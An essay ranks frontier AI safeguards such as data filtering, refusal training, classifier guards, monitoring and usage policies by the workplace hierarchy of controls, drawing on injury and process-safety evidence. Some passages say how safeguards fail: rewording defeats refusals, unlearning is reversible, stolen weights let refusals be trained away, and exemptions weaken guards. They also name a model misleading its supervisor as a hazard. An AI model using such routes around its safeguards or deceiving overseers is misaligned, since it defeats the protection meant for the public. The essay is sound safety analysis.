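# Ranking frontier AI safety measures by the occupational hierarchy of controls

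## The hierarchy of controls and how AI safeguards can be sorted by it

The hierarchy of controls is a ranking of protective measures that safety professionals use to decide how to deal with a workplace hazard, meaning a potential source of harm such as a toxic solvent or an unguarded blade. Its five tiers, from top to bottom, are removing the hazard, replacing it, physical barriers, rules and training, and protective clothing. Measures lower in the ranking depend more on people behaving as they should.

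Frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable AI models, face a comparable choice. They publish long accounts of their safeguards, which include training models to refuse dangerous requests, screening conversations, banning customers, instructing staff and promising to hold back models that prove too dangerous. These measures differ much as an extractor fan differs from a warning sign. Sorting them by tier applies decades of evidence on workplace injuries to a field with a short record of its own, and helps show which company commitments deserve trust. No published work appears to rank AI safeguards by all five tiers, so most of the placements below are new, and a reason is given for each.

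### Five tiers and one printing ink

The best-known version is the *Hierarchy of Controls* from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). It lists elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment, from most to least preferred. A print shop that uses solvent-based ink shows how they differ. The solvent evaporates, and the workers at the press breathe the vapour.

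Elimination removes the source of the hazard. If the owner sends the catalogue out electronically instead of printing it, nobody in the shop can inhale solvent from that job, however careless they are. Substitution replaces the source with something less dangerous. NIOSH's example is using plant-based ink instead of solvent-based ink. Somebody still handles ink, but it does less harm. The owner has to check the replacement first, because it can carry its own risks or combine badly with other substances in the workplace.

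An engineering control leaves the solvent in place but puts a barrier between it and the worker, such as an extraction hood over the print shop's press or an enclosure around the rollers. An administrative control changes how people work but leaves the ink and the press as they are. For example, the manager might rotate staff so that nobody spends a whole day at the press, or admit only trained operators to the press room. The last tier is personal protective equipment, which in this case means a respirator and gloves. It helps only workers who wear it correctly and consistently, and the employer has to keep inspecting it, replacing it and training people to use it.

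NIOSH explains the ranking by how much the controls depend on people. The three upper tiers "control exposures without significant human interaction", while the two lower ones demand continuing effort from workers and supervisors. Suppose two operators in the shop are ill and a large job is late. If the shop no longer uses solvent, the pressure makes no difference to anyone's lungs. The hood keeps working as long as somebody has maintained it and nobody turns it off. But job rotation ends as soon as the supervisor wants the fastest operator at the press all day, and the respirator stays on its hook because it is hot and the operator is in a hurry. How large the difference is between the upper and lower tiers is a question for injury studies.

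Engineering controls vary widely in quality. According to NIOSH, the most effective ones are part of the original design, block the hazard at its source, need minimal action from users, prevent users from modifying or interfering with them, and don't make the work harder. For example, a noisy hood gives the operator a reason to turn it off, and a switch beside the operator makes that easy to do.

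NIOSH ranks controls by their general effectiveness but accepts the use of lower tiers, for instance while an employer is still installing a better control. It also notes that elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to add to an existing process but may be the simplest and cheapest at the design stage. They can likewise be hard to add to a model that a company has already trained.

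Other bodies draw the tiers differently. *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool* (Johnson, 2024), which presents a white paper from AIHA, a US association for occupational health specialists, describes NIOSH's pyramid as one version of a flexible concept. It still ranks warnings, procedures and protective equipment lowest, because they depend on action by workers. *Hazard and Risk*, from the Canadian Centre for Occupational Health and Safety (CCOHS), describes a Canadian standard that puts alarms and warning signs in their own layer, between engineering and administrative controls. An alarm can sound automatically, but it protects people only if someone responds. AI companies run many alarms of this sort, such as software that flags a suspicious conversation for a human reviewer.

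### The three-step version for products, and Article 9

An employer can train and discipline the people who handle a hazard. A manufacturer that sells to strangers has far less hold over them. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for the writers of international safety standards that is better known as Guide 51, addresses products and systems of every kind and reduces the hierarchy to three steps:

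1. inherently safe design
2. guards and protective devices
3. information for end users

Inherently safe design means eliminating hazards or reducing risks by changing the product's design or operating characteristics, so it covers both elimination and substitution. Guards correspond to engineering controls. Information for users covers part of the administrative tier, and the guide treats training, protective equipment and the organisation of work as additional measures while the product is in use. Its reasoning closely resembles NIOSH's. Protection built into the product is likely to last, whereas experience shows that good guards can fail, that people bypass them, and that users may not follow instructions. ISO/IEC therefore forbid designers to offer information as a substitute for safe design or guards.

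Guide 51 also makes designers responsible for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. It adds that training and compulsory equipment often control risks in a workplace to an extent that is impossible in a home. A chatbot open to the public is more like a home appliance than workplace equipment. Its developer cannot supervise the users but can foresee that some will ask for things they should not have. An AI company therefore has less reason than an employer to rely on the lowest tiers.

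The European Union's AI Act contains a similar sequence for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes uses such as recruitment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online edition of the provision as it stood in July 2026, requires providers first to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, they must then adopt mitigation and control measures for risks they cannot eliminate. They must also supply information and, where appropriate, training to deployers, the organisations that use the system.

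The match with Guide 51 is close but incomplete. ISO/IEC state an order of priority explicitly, whereas in Article 9 it follows from the wording of the middle duty, which concerns only the risks that design has not eliminated. The phrase "mitigation and control measures" also does not distinguish technical barriers from rules, so a provider could try to satisfy it with either. The legislators also softened the design duty, which in the original proposal called for risk reduction "as far as possible", without the reference to technical feasibility. Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the draft provision as a backup for risks that remain once a provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems.

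Providers still have time to prepare. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that an amending regulation moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems back 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but left the risk management duties unchanged. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the whole Act takes effect. General-purpose models, the main product of the frontier companies, come under a separate chapter. Article 9 is therefore evidence that lawmakers accept this ordering for AI, but it does not bind a frontier model as such.

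### What the safeguards are, and whose behaviour they depend on

A language model learns from a very large body of text. Its weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who copies them can run and alter the model. After this initial training, companies train the model further on feedback or examples from people and other AI systems. Part of this further training, called refusal training, teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A classifier guard is a separate model that screens requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

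Two further safeguards are documents. A usage policy sets the company's rules for how customers may use its models. A safety framework is a published statement of which safeguards the company will apply as its models become more dangerous. People often call several of these safeguards "guardrails" without distinguishing between them. The University of York's *AI Guardrails* (2024), the announcement of a white paper on the subject, suggests that this single label may be too simple and draws on safety engineering for more specific strategies.

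For AI, the hazard that corresponds to the solvent in the workplace scheme is a model's dangerous capability or behaviour. The capability might be knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. The behaviour might be a readiness to delete files or mislead a supervisor during a task. A model can have a dangerous capability without behaving dangerously. For example, a model that reliably declines to discuss a pathogen may still hold everything it learned about it.

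In the print shop, the worker who should wear the respirator is also the person who gets sick without it. AI companies can rarely rely on that kind of self-interest. Some harms do fall on users, but in cases of misuse, the person who has to follow the rule wants to do the damage and has no self-protective reason to comply, while the people in danger may never have used the product. Whether the ranking holds against a determined opponent needs to be examined separately.

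A safeguard can depend on the conduct of users, staff, executives or the model itself. Users decide whether to respect a usage policy. Staff, who are often also a new model's first users, decide whether to investigate a flagged account or follow a security procedure. Executives decide whether to release a model and whether to honor a promise that has become difficult to keep. The model differs from a physical hazard such as the solvent in an ink because its answers can change with the wording of a request. A safeguard that works only if the model acts as its developers trained it to act therefore resembles workplace training, which works only if workers do what they were taught.

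### Three questions for sorting a safeguard

NIOSH's account of what makes a control strong translates into three questions that one can put to any AI safeguard:

1. Does the measure change the hazard?
2. Does it act without anyone deciding to use it?
3. Who can switch it off, grant exemptions or rewrite it?

A measure that removes a dangerous capability or behaviour is elimination, and one that replaces it with a less dangerous one is substitution. The tier of any other measure depends on whether someone has to make a decision each time for it to work. Injury-prevention researchers call controls that need such a decision active and those that don't passive. For example, a respirator is active, and an extraction hood that starts with the press is passive. Passive barriers are engineering controls. Active measures are administrative controls, unless they consist of equipment that the people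 in danger must use themselves, which counts as protective equipment.

A measure's place in the hierarchy depends partly on who can remove it. If the person a barrier is meant to restrain can remove it at will, it works only as a rule for that person, though it may still be a real barrier for everyone else.

Wayne's *The Hierarchy of Controls (or how to stop devs from dropping prod)* applies all five tiers to a software accident of Wayne's own, in which a junior developer typed a command into the wrong window and damaged a company's live database. Wayne distinguishes the middle tiers by effort, since an engineering control takes effort to break and an administrative control takes effort to follow. A policy that junior staff must not connect to the live database is administrative, but withholding the access keys from them turns it into an engineering control.

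Wayne also describes a team that was supposed to release new software only at quiet hours and added a line to its release program to block releases at peak times. According to a footnote, the program had an override option, so colleagues who knew about it were again only being asked not to release at peak times. The equivalent at an AI company is a classifier guard that runs automatically but lets staff exempt customers. For an exempted customer, the only protection is whatever judgement and paperwork preceded the exemption.

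Wayne found protective equipment the hardest tier to apply to AI, since anything that stands between a person and a program is itself software. The nearest equivalent is probably helping outsiders defend themselves, for example with tools that let a hospital find and repair weaknesses in its network before an attacker uses an AI model to exploit them. The people in danger have to adopt these tools and keep using them, as workers do with respirators.

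### Two earlier attempts to put AI safeguards in order

The review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026) comes closest to a ranking. It cites Guide 51's three steps and, in an attempt to align with them, arranges AI mitigations by the level at which each one acts. Data-level measures come first, chiefly filtering dangerous material out of the text a model learns from. Model-level measures come second and include refusal training and "unlearning", which tries to remove a capability after training. System-level measures come third and include monitoring, classifiers and other safeguards around the model. Ecosystem-level measures come last, and in these developers give governments and other outsiders information and tools.

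This ordering applies the main idea of safe design to AI, that protection should start as near the source as possible. A high position in it does not guarantee that a measure works well, and Ziosi and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet choose AI mitigations by their expected effectiveness. They cite emerging evidence that filtering can leave a model robustly ignorant of complex scientific subjects but does much less against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Unlearning suppresses harmful capabilities in most situations, but adversarial users can easily bring them back. For refusals, the review cites a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from several leading companies.

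Distance from the source also differs from dependence on behaviour. The review places refusal training before classifier guards because refusal training acts inside the model. This order does not reflect a guard's ability to block an answer even when the model has failed to refuse. Ziosi and colleagues also leave security out of scope, including the protection of model weights. The omission matters for any ranking because someone who steals the weights can run the model without a classifier and train the refusals away.

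The largest published inventory, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), takes another approach. It collects 831 proposed mitigations from 13 documents and sorts 815 of them into four categories and 23 subcategories. One category covers technical and security controls, and the others cover governance and oversight, operational processes, and transparency and accountability. Operational processes are the largest group, with 295 entries, more than a third of the total.

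The three non-technical categories are defined mostly as structures, procedures and disclosures, so much of their content would fall in the administrative tier. The counts are not evidence of company practice. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that how often a measure appears does not indicate how important or widely adopted it is, and the category boundaries do not follow the tiers in any case. More basically, the hierarchy ranks ways of controlling a particular hazard, so it cannot rank the many inventory entries that do not specify the risk they are meant to address.

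Testing and auditing is the most frequent subcategory, with 127 entries, but testing is a safety activity rather than a control. A test can provide evidence about whether a model gives dangerous help, but it reduces exposure only if someone responds by delaying the release or adding a barrier. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a related criticism of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. It argues that frontier AI safety cases rely on the absence of bad results in tests around deployment, whereas an aircraft maker argues from engineering decisions made throughout development.

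### A provisional placement

Refusal training is the hardest safeguard to place. It changes the model, which is a reason to classify it as substitution. Ziosi and colleagues describe model-level measures as "technical engineering controls". But the dangerous knowledge can remain in the model, and protection then depends on how the model responds to each request, much as a workplace rule depends on trained employees following it. The table puts refusal training in the engineering tier because no human has to activate it, and marks the placement as disputed.

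Withholding a finished model removes the hazard for the public, but the hazard remains in full inside the company, and the executives who withheld the model can release it later. Data filtering has a stronger claim to the top tier, but it counts as elimination only if the model actually lacks the capability. Monitoring that alerts a reviewer fits the Canadian layer for alarms better than any of NIOSH's five tiers, and Ziosi and colleagues likewise treat monitoring mainly as a means of detection and escalation. Protecting weights combines technical barriers with staff procedures, which belong in different tiers.

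| Safeguard | Changes the hazard? | Acts without a decision each time? | Who can lift it | Provisional tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous material out of training data | Yes, where it works | Yes | Anyone able to train the weights on new material | Elimination or substitution (disputed: depends on the capability) |
| Withholding a finished model | Only for outsiders | Yes, until executives reconsider | Executives | Elimination for the public (disputed: the hazard remains inside the company) |
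| Technical protection of model weights | No | Yes | Security staff and executives | Engineering |
| Refusal training | Behaviour, but often not knowledge | Yes, if the model acts as trained | Users who find the right wording; anyone who holds the weights | Engineering (disputed: substitution or administrative) |
| Classifier guard | No | Yes | Staff who set its limits or grant exemptions | Engineering |
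| Monitoring that alerts a reviewer | No | The alert does, the response does not | Reviewers and their managers | Between engineering and administrative (disputed) |
| Usage policy | No | No | Users by ignoring it; the company by rewriting it | Administrative |
| Staff procedures, including those for weight security | No | No | Staff and managers | Administrative |
| Safety framework, with promises to test and disclose | No | No | Executives | Administrative |
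| Defensive tools for outsiders | No | Usually not | The people who must adopt them | Personal protective equipment (disputed: loose analogy) |

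## What injury studies show about each tier

The placements above are useful only if measures in the upper tiers prevent more harm than those below them. NIOSH and ISO/IEC support their rankings mainly by reasoning about how people behave. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) tests a wide range of measures against injury records. It is a systematic review, which means the researchers searched for every study that met set criteria and then compared the results. They screened 60,666 records and kept 100 studies, which evaluated 120 interventions in settings from hospitals to logging sites. They last searched in July 2015, so the review contains no study from the past eleven years.

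The studies vary in how well they can separate a measure's effect from other changes at the workplace. Of the 120 evaluations, 20 come from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the measure. Another 43 come from controlled before-and-after studies, which compare the change at one workplace with the change at a similar one that carried on as usual. The remaining 57 come from studies with serial measures, which track injuries at three or more points in time, often without a separate comparison group. Dyreborg and colleagues rated 38 of the evaluations as high quality, 32 as moderate and 50 as low.

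In their review, Dyreborg and colleagues sorted measures by whether they act on individuals, on groups or on the structure of the workplace, rather than by the five tiers. They counted elimination and substitution as engineering controls, so the top two tiers do not yet have a pooled figure of their own. They recommend that future studies separate them.

### How to read the results

Most results in the review are odds ratios. The odds of injury are the number of people injured divided by the number not injured. If 50 of a firm's 1,000 workers are injured in a year, the odds are 50 to 950, or about 0.053. A measure with an odds ratio of 0.28 multiplies those odds by 0.28, which leaves about 15 injured workers instead of 50. A ratio of 1 means the measure makes no difference, and a ratio above 1 means more injuries with it than without it. Some studies instead give a rate ratio, which compares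 injuries per hour worked or per some other unit of exposure and can be read in much the same way.

The figures in brackets below are 95% confidence intervals. They show roughly which true effects are compatible with the data. For an odds ratio of 0.28 with an interval of 0.10 to 0.75, the firm could expect between 5 and 38 injured workers. If an interval includes 1, the data are compatible with the measure having no effect, but they do not show that it had none. An interval from 0.95 to 1.05 would exclude any effect of practical importance, while one from 0.3 to 3 would still allow a large effect in either direction.

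Dyreborg and colleagues grade the evidence separately from the size of the effect. They call evidence "strong" if at least three high-quality studies agree. One high-quality study is enough for "limited" evidence, while a single moderate study, or any number of poor ones, is "insufficient".

### Engineering controls

For engineering controls in the first year, the review gives an odds ratio of 0.28 (0.10–0.75). This is a large effect, but it combines the results of only two controlled before-and-after studies. Grimmond and colleagues evaluated a redesigned hospital container for used needles and blades and found an odds ratio of 0.18 (0.11–0.29). Banco and colleagues gave young workers a safer knife for opening cases of goods and found an odds ratio of 0.51 (0.19–1.37).

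The 0.18 for containers covers only injuries that the containers caused. For all injuries from sharp instruments, the odds ratio was 0.85 (0.74–0.99), because most such injuries happen elsewhere. An engineering control can almost eliminate one source of harm without affecting the others, and the same would be true of a classifier guard that screens only for biological weapons.

A randomised trial gives the ranking less support. Van der Molen and colleagues supplied some hospital wards with safety needles and found an odds ratio of 0.72 (0.29–1.83). In another arm, where staff attended a one-hour interactive session about needlestick injuries, the odds ratio was 0.45 (0.15–1.31). Both intervals include 1 and they largely overlap, so the trial does not show whether the needles or the session worked better.

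Logging offers a better comparison and involves a control closer to the top of the hierarchy. Bell studied companies in West Virginia that replaced much of their chainsaw work with feller-bunchers, machines that cut trees while the operator sits in a cab. This is substitution in NIOSH's terms. Compared with the rest of the industry, the odds ratio for injury was 0.27 (0.14–0.52) over more than three years. The state also ran a safety initiative for loggers, with eight hours of training for company representatives, site visits and incentives. Its odds ratio was 1.00 (0.44–2.27). The second interval is wide, but both results come from the same industry and state, which makes the difference hard to dismiss.

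In Harms-Ringdahl's study of a paper mill, the odds ratio for accidents was 0.44 (0.26–0.74) compared with another department after the mill redesigned a production line. Dyreborg and colleagues see a serious risk that this figure overstates the benefit, because the redesigned unit had started with about six times as many accidents as the comparison unit. Companies tend to act after an unusually bad period, and such periods often end without any intervention.

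The reviewers find strong evidence that engineering controls have a moderate effect for up to three years, but only limited evidence of a small effect after that.

The case for elimination itself still rests mostly on logic, because a hazard that is gone can't do harm. A trial could show how often employers who report eliminating a hazard have really done so, and whether the replacement brought new hazards. The review does not answer either question.

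### Needles that staff could avoid using, and lifts that they did avoid

Hospitals have provided the most useful test of whether a control should depend on the user's decision. A needlestick injury happens when a nurse or doctor accidentally pricks themselves with a used needle, which can transmit infections from the patient's blood. Manufacturers sell needles that retract or are covered by a sheath after use. A hospital can replace its old needles with these, or stock both and let staff choose.

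Smollen and colleagues evaluated a safety version of the butterfly needle, a small winged needle for drawing blood. The rate of needlestick injuries fell to 0.20 times its earlier level (0.07–0.55) and stayed lower through a year and a half of follow-up. Whitby and colleagues found a rate ratio of 0.49 (0.43–0.56) after a hospital replaced conventional needles with safety devices. Both hospitals trained their staff and then removed the old equipment. Reddy and Emery studied an 800-bed hospital in Texas that introduced safety syringes and needleless drips throughout but left the older devices available, and found a rate ratio of 0.78 (0.65–0.93).

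If each hospital would otherwise have had 100 injuries, these ratios imply that 20, 49 and 78 would remain. The pattern fits the idea that people go back to familiar equipment when they can, but it doesn't prove it. The hospitals also differed in their devices, staff and the procedures they counted, and Dyreborg and colleagues rate the Texas study as lower in quality. They suggest continued access to old needles only as a possible reason for the smaller effect.

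Rogues and colleagues studied an intermediate case, an active control with a sheath that the worker had to trigger after drawing blood. The hospital had also removed the old needles and run a campaign and training. The odds ratio was 0.62 (0.51–0.75). With such a device, staff decide whether to pick it up and whether to activate it, and a hospital can remove the first decision even when it cannot remove the second. For AI, the first decision corresponds to a customer's choice between versions of the model with and without a guard.

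Prunet and colleagues compared automatic, manually triggered and conventional catheters in a randomised trial. The automatic type protected the surroundings from blood splashes better than either of the others. An effect size can't be calculated from the published data, and the result concerns splashes, not injuries. Still, the trial is one of the few direct comparisons between passive (automatic) and active (manually triggered) versions of the same control.

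Patient lifts are a control where staff keep both decisions. These machines take the weight when a nurse moves a patient, but fetching one takes time, and a nurse can always lift by hand. Schoenfisch and colleagues followed two hospitals that bought mobile lifts and adopted a policy of minimal manual lifting. The rate ratio for muscle and joint injuries was 1.01 (0.79–1.29) in the medical centre, essentially no change, and 0.56 (0.46–0.87) in the community hospital. However, staff in these hospitals seldom used the equipment. The institution had also begun to charge each clinical unit for its own work injuries, and the reviewers think that this made people report fewer of them, so the lower rate in the community hospital may not mean that the lifts prevented injuries.

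Lifts can do better than this. Alamgir and colleagues found a rate ratio of 0.56 (0.47–0.67) over the four years after three long-term care facilities installed ceiling lifts, and the decline was gradual. A ceiling lift is already in the room, so using it takes less effort than finding a mobile one. This convenience may explain part of the difference in results, although no study in the review isolates its effect.

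### Training, rules and inspections

Most AI safeguards outside the model are rules, procedures or promises, so the lower tiers are the relevant comparison. The table gives Dyreborg and colleagues' results for the main kinds of measure. Its last column converts each interval into the range of changes in the odds of injury consistent with the data.

| Measure | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Change in odds compatible with the data |
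|---|---|---|
| 15-minute training in using case cutters | 0.91 (0.39–2.12) | −61% to +112% |
| Lectures and teaching, three studies combined | 0.90 (0.56–1.46) | −44% to +46% |
| Back-injury training, US postal workers | 1.11 (0.90–1.37) | −10% to +37% |
| Driver training, Swedish telephone company | 0.60 (0.43–0.83) | −57% to −17% |
| US legislation requiring safer needles | 0.68 (0.66–0.70) | −34% to −30% |
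| US legislation on cutting power to machines during maintenance | 1.05 (0.87–1.27) | −13% to +27% |
| Inspections and enforcement after one to three years, controlled studies | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | −7% to −3% |
| Inspections in Ontario, randomised trial | 0.99 (0.90–1.09) | −10% to +9% |
| Voluntary consultation in Ontario, same trial | 1.05 (0.92–1.20) | −8% to +20% |
| Administrative controls alone | None calculable | Unknown |

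Daltroy and colleagues tested the back-injury course on about 4,000 postal workers. Their result comes close to showing that the course does not work, since it rules out a benefit of more than 10%. The study of the 15-minute course on case cutters also had a result close to 1, where 1 means no effect, but it was too small to rule out either a large benefit or a large harm. Reporting both results as "no effect" would hide this difference.

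Training can also succeed. The Swedish drivers in the table practised manoeuvring, skidding and driving in traffic for nearly eight hours, and they had fewer accidents over the next two years. Gregersen and colleagues tested this training and three other methods at the drivers' company. Drivers who met in small groups to discuss road safety had an odds ratio of 0.53 (0.36–0.77). The odds ratio was 0.72 (0.53–0.96) for a group bonus that shrank with each accident and 1.39 (0.96–2.01) for an information campaign with films and pamphlets. Management's promise to follow up drivers' suggestions may have contributed to the discussion groups' result, and the bonus gave colleagues a reason to hide accidents from each other. Still, some measures in the lower half of the hierarchy can work. Dyreborg and colleagues say only that employers should not expect training to reduce injuries without other,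 more effective efforts.

Legislation belongs to no tier, because a law can require almost anything. Its effect appears to depend on what it requires. The US needle legislation obliged hospitals to use safer devices, and injuries fell by about a third. The standard on cutting power to machines asks employers and workers to follow a procedure, and the researchers who evaluated it suspected that many firms did not comply. The reviewers found no convincing effect from two other laws, which required training or education for surface miners and for teenagers who drive tractors. They judge the evidence on legislation to be limited, with effects between small and moderate, partly because firms often act while legislators are still negotiating, which makes it hard to say when a law begins to work.

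Enforcement has a small but fairly consistent effect on injuries. The review gives two different odds ratios for follow-up beyond three years, 0.77 in its main text and 0.96 in its summary table. By either figure, inspections reduce injuries less than the better engineering controls do. But a 5% reduction across a whole country can prevent more injuries than a 70% reduction in a few hospitals. Inspections that led to citations or penalties tended to work better than advisory visits.

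The Ontario trial is especially relevant to AI companies, most of whose commitments are soft regulation. Hogg-Johnson and colleagues offered one group of firms a consultant from their industry's safety association, who could review their practices, look for gaps and help write a plan. The association also sold training and certification. Injuries did not fall, and the interval of 0.92 to 1.20 makes a large benefit from this kind of help unlikely. Foley and colleagues found similar results for consultations in Washington State, with odds ratios of 0.97 (0.93–1.01) at fixed sites such as factories and 0.92 (0.85–1.00) at mobile ones such as construction sites.

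These results concern advice to willing firms. They don't cover public promises, binding industry agreements or audits whose findings outsiders can read, so they are a reason to ask for evidence about such measures rather than dismiss them. Firms in the comparison group were also subject to the same safety laws and threat of inspection, which would make any effect of the trial's measures look smaller.

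The evidence is weakest for administrative controls. The reviewers found one study that supported them, in which small liquor stores changed how they handled cash and improved their lighting and signs. Robberies and shoplifting fell, especially in stores that followed more of the advice, though lighting is hardly an administrative measure. In a second study, nurses adopted precautions for handling blood, but this had no significant effect on their main source of exposure. Neither study yields a usable effect size. The fourth tier is therefore ranked below the third mainly on reasoning and indirect evidence, and nobody has properly measured the difference between them.

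Workplaces still rely heavily on it. *The Hierarchy of Controls as an Approach to Visualize the Impact* (Ajslev, Møller and colleagues, 2022) followed 12 safety coordinators on Danish building projects for 107 working days. Experts had nominated them as particularly good at their jobs. The coordinators put 280 measures in place, of which about 54% were administrative and 35% were engineering controls. Only two, or 0.7%, were eliminations. Ajslev and colleagues counted safety meetings and site walks as measures, which increases the administrative share. They also assumed that higher tiers work better and did not collect injury data to test this.

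### Two results that do not fit

Dyreborg and colleagues conclude that engineering controls work best when they are passive. In the trials and controlled before-and-after studies, passive controls have a combined odds ratio of 0.31 (0.24–0.42), but the review gives no matching figure for active controls. It gives odds ratios for both only in the studies with serial measures, where they are almost equal, at 0.55 (0.30–1.01) for active controls and 0.58 (0.46–0.71) for passive controls.

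These figures do not show a stronger effect for passive controls, although the reviewers think they still point to one. The estimate for active controls is slightly lower, and the narrower interval for passive controls means that their effect is more certain, not that it is larger. Intervals this wide could easily hide a true difference.

Part of the problem may be how the reviewers sorted the controls. They list the ceiling lifts among controls that work independently of human behaviour, but elsewhere use the same study as an example of equipment that workers must decide to use. The two groups in the calculation therefore probably each contain both kinds of control. This leaves the preference for passive controls resting mostly on the hospital comparisons and the plausible explanation behind them. It is a reasonable working assumption, but it has less support than the broader finding that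 engineering controls outperform teaching and advice.

The other difficulty is that the review counts surgical gloves and firefighters' uniforms as engineering controls, because they place a barrier between the person and the hazard, while NIOSH would put them in the bottom tier. Jensen and colleagues found that wearing two pairs of gloves during abdominal operations reduced the odds of a perforation that exposed the surgeon (odds ratio 0.33, 0.21–0.51). Prezant and colleagues found that the odds of leg burns among New York firefighters fell after the department issued a new protective uniform (odds ratio 0.36, 0.34–0.39).

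Both results are weaker than they look. The glove study measured perforations, not infections. Among the firefighters, head burns also fell by 40% even though the new uniform did not cover the head, so something else about the fires or the firefighting must have changed. Even after a large discount for these problems, the effects are respectable for the bottom tier. If both studies are classified as NIOSH would classify them, protective equipment performs about as well as many engineering controls and much better than lectures, and the order of the tiers no longer matches the order of the results.

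In these cases, as in the more successful needle programmes, someone other than the wearer made the decision. The fire department issued the uniform to everyone, and the researchers assigned the second pair of gloves. Bull reports a more extreme example from a Norwegian metalworking firm that made eye protection compulsory. Workers who did not comply received two warnings and then lost their jobs. Eye injuries fell from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and the rate stayed low for ten years. This was a single workplace without a comparison group, but a drop of 93% is unlikely to be chance. Eye protection ranks low in the hierarchy, but it was effective here because the employer could easily see who was wearing glasses and could impose a serious penalty on those who were not.

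This suggests judging AI safeguards less by their label and more by who has to act, whether anyone can see if they did, and what happens if they didn't. A usage policy and the Norwegian rule about glasses are both rules, but an AI company sees much less of what its customers do than an employer sees of its workers, and losing an account is a much milder penalty than losing a job.

### How often automatic systems and people fail

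Injury studies count harm after it happens. Engineers at chemical plants and refineries cannot wait for enough explosions to measure risk this way, so they estimate each protective system's probability of failure on demand, which is how often it will fail when it is needed. A value of 0.1 means the system fails one time in ten.

A trip detects that pressure or temperature has passed a safe limit and shuts the equipment down by itself, whereas an alarm relies on an operator to act. According to *Control systems*, a guidance document from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), engineers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten. One in a hundred may be achievable with exceptional care over the alarms, instructions and training, and continued monitoring of those arrangements, but HSE does not accept a lower figure.

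An international standard grades automatic safety systems by safety integrity level, each of which covers a range of failure probabilities. For systems that have to act no more than once a year, the lowest level covers probabilities from 0.01 up to 0.1 and the next covers 0.001 up to 0.01, according to a summary by the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs. In 1,000 emergencies, a system at the lowest level would therefore miss between 10 and 100, and one at the next level between 1 and 10, compared with about 100 for a typical operator.

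An operator with excellent support is as reliable as a trip on the border between the two levels, and a poor trip is hardly better than an ordinary operator. Mechanical devices vary even more. In a table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), published failure probabilities for pressure relief valves run from 0.1 to 0.00001. AIChE uses 0.01 for initial screening, assuming adequate design, inspection and maintenance. Testing justifies ranking a barrier above a human response. According to HSE, the reliability of automatic systems also depends critically on finding and repairing dangerous faults.

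Regulators are also more suspicious of more ambitious claims about human reliability. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* (updated December 2020) sets a threshold at 0.1, a tenfold reduction in risk. If a company relies on an alarm and its operator for a reduction up to that level, the arrangement needs special management. If the company claims more, the operator becomes part of a formal safety system, and the whole arrangement has to meet the standard for such systems. HSE deliberately leaves open how reliable a given operator is, because estimating it takes specialist knowledge and is itself prone to error. Slides from the regulator's laboratory, HSL (2016), raise the further problem of establishing that operators still perform as well as the original estimate assumed. A crew that has not seen a real emergency for a decade is harder to test than a valve, which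 an engineer can test every year.

HSE sets strict conditions for relying on an alarm. The operator's response should be written down, simple and always the same. The alarm has to stand out from all others and stay visible while it is active, and the company should verify that the operator has time to respond. Plants also need to prevent alarm floods, in which so many warnings arrive together that the operator cannot deal with the important ones.

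Monitoring that alerts a reviewer is an alarm in this sense, while a classifier guard that blocks an answer is closer to a trip. The process-industry values support ranking the guard higher, but they can't be applied directly to AI models because they are for systems that have to act at most once a year, and a public model handles requests continuously. For equipment under constant demand, engineers use a failure rate per hour instead. A guard that misses one dangerous request in a hundred would rank well among industrial trips, but it could still let through a dangerous answer every day if enough people asked.

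### Guards that operators defeat

Failure probabilities of this kind assume that the system is still connected, but on factory machines it often isn't. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published by the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) in February 2024, presents a survey of 839 people, most of them safety professionals. They estimated that workers defeat the safeguards on 27.2% of the machines in their companies, 17.2% temporarily for a particular task and 10% permanently. Permanent defeat also endangers colleagues who do not know that the guard no longer works.

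These estimates come from people who chose to answer a questionnaire, and their answers varied widely. Earlier work also suggests that guards are often defeated. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, surveyed about 1,000 experts and examined about 200 machines. DGUV reported that the experts put the share of affected machines at no less than 37%. Most of the machines with defeated guards were modern and carried the European mark of conformity, so old technology did not explain the problem. The lower figure in the newer survey may reflect progress, which 57.3% of its respondents believed they had seen, but the two studies differ too much for a firm comparison. According to EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item about the newer survey, defeated guards cause roughly 10,000 injuries a year in Germany.

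Workers defeat guards mainly when the guards obstruct their work. In the DGUV survey, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting among the tasks for which this happens most often, and about half named setting up or repairing a machine. These jobs may require a worker to watch the moving parts up close, and not every manufacturer provides a safe mode for doing so. The type of guard matters too. In the survey, 45.4% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as a door that stops the machine when it opens. The figure was 32.1% for fixed guards and 14.9% for devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches through a beam. DGUV attributes the lower figure for these devices to people finding them less of a hindrance.

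This supports NIOSH's advice that a control should not make the work harder. Similarly, if an AI classifier guard keeps blocking legitimate biology questions, researchers have a reason to ask for an exemption, and the company has a commercial reason to grant it. The false alarm rate therefore affects safety as well as convenience.

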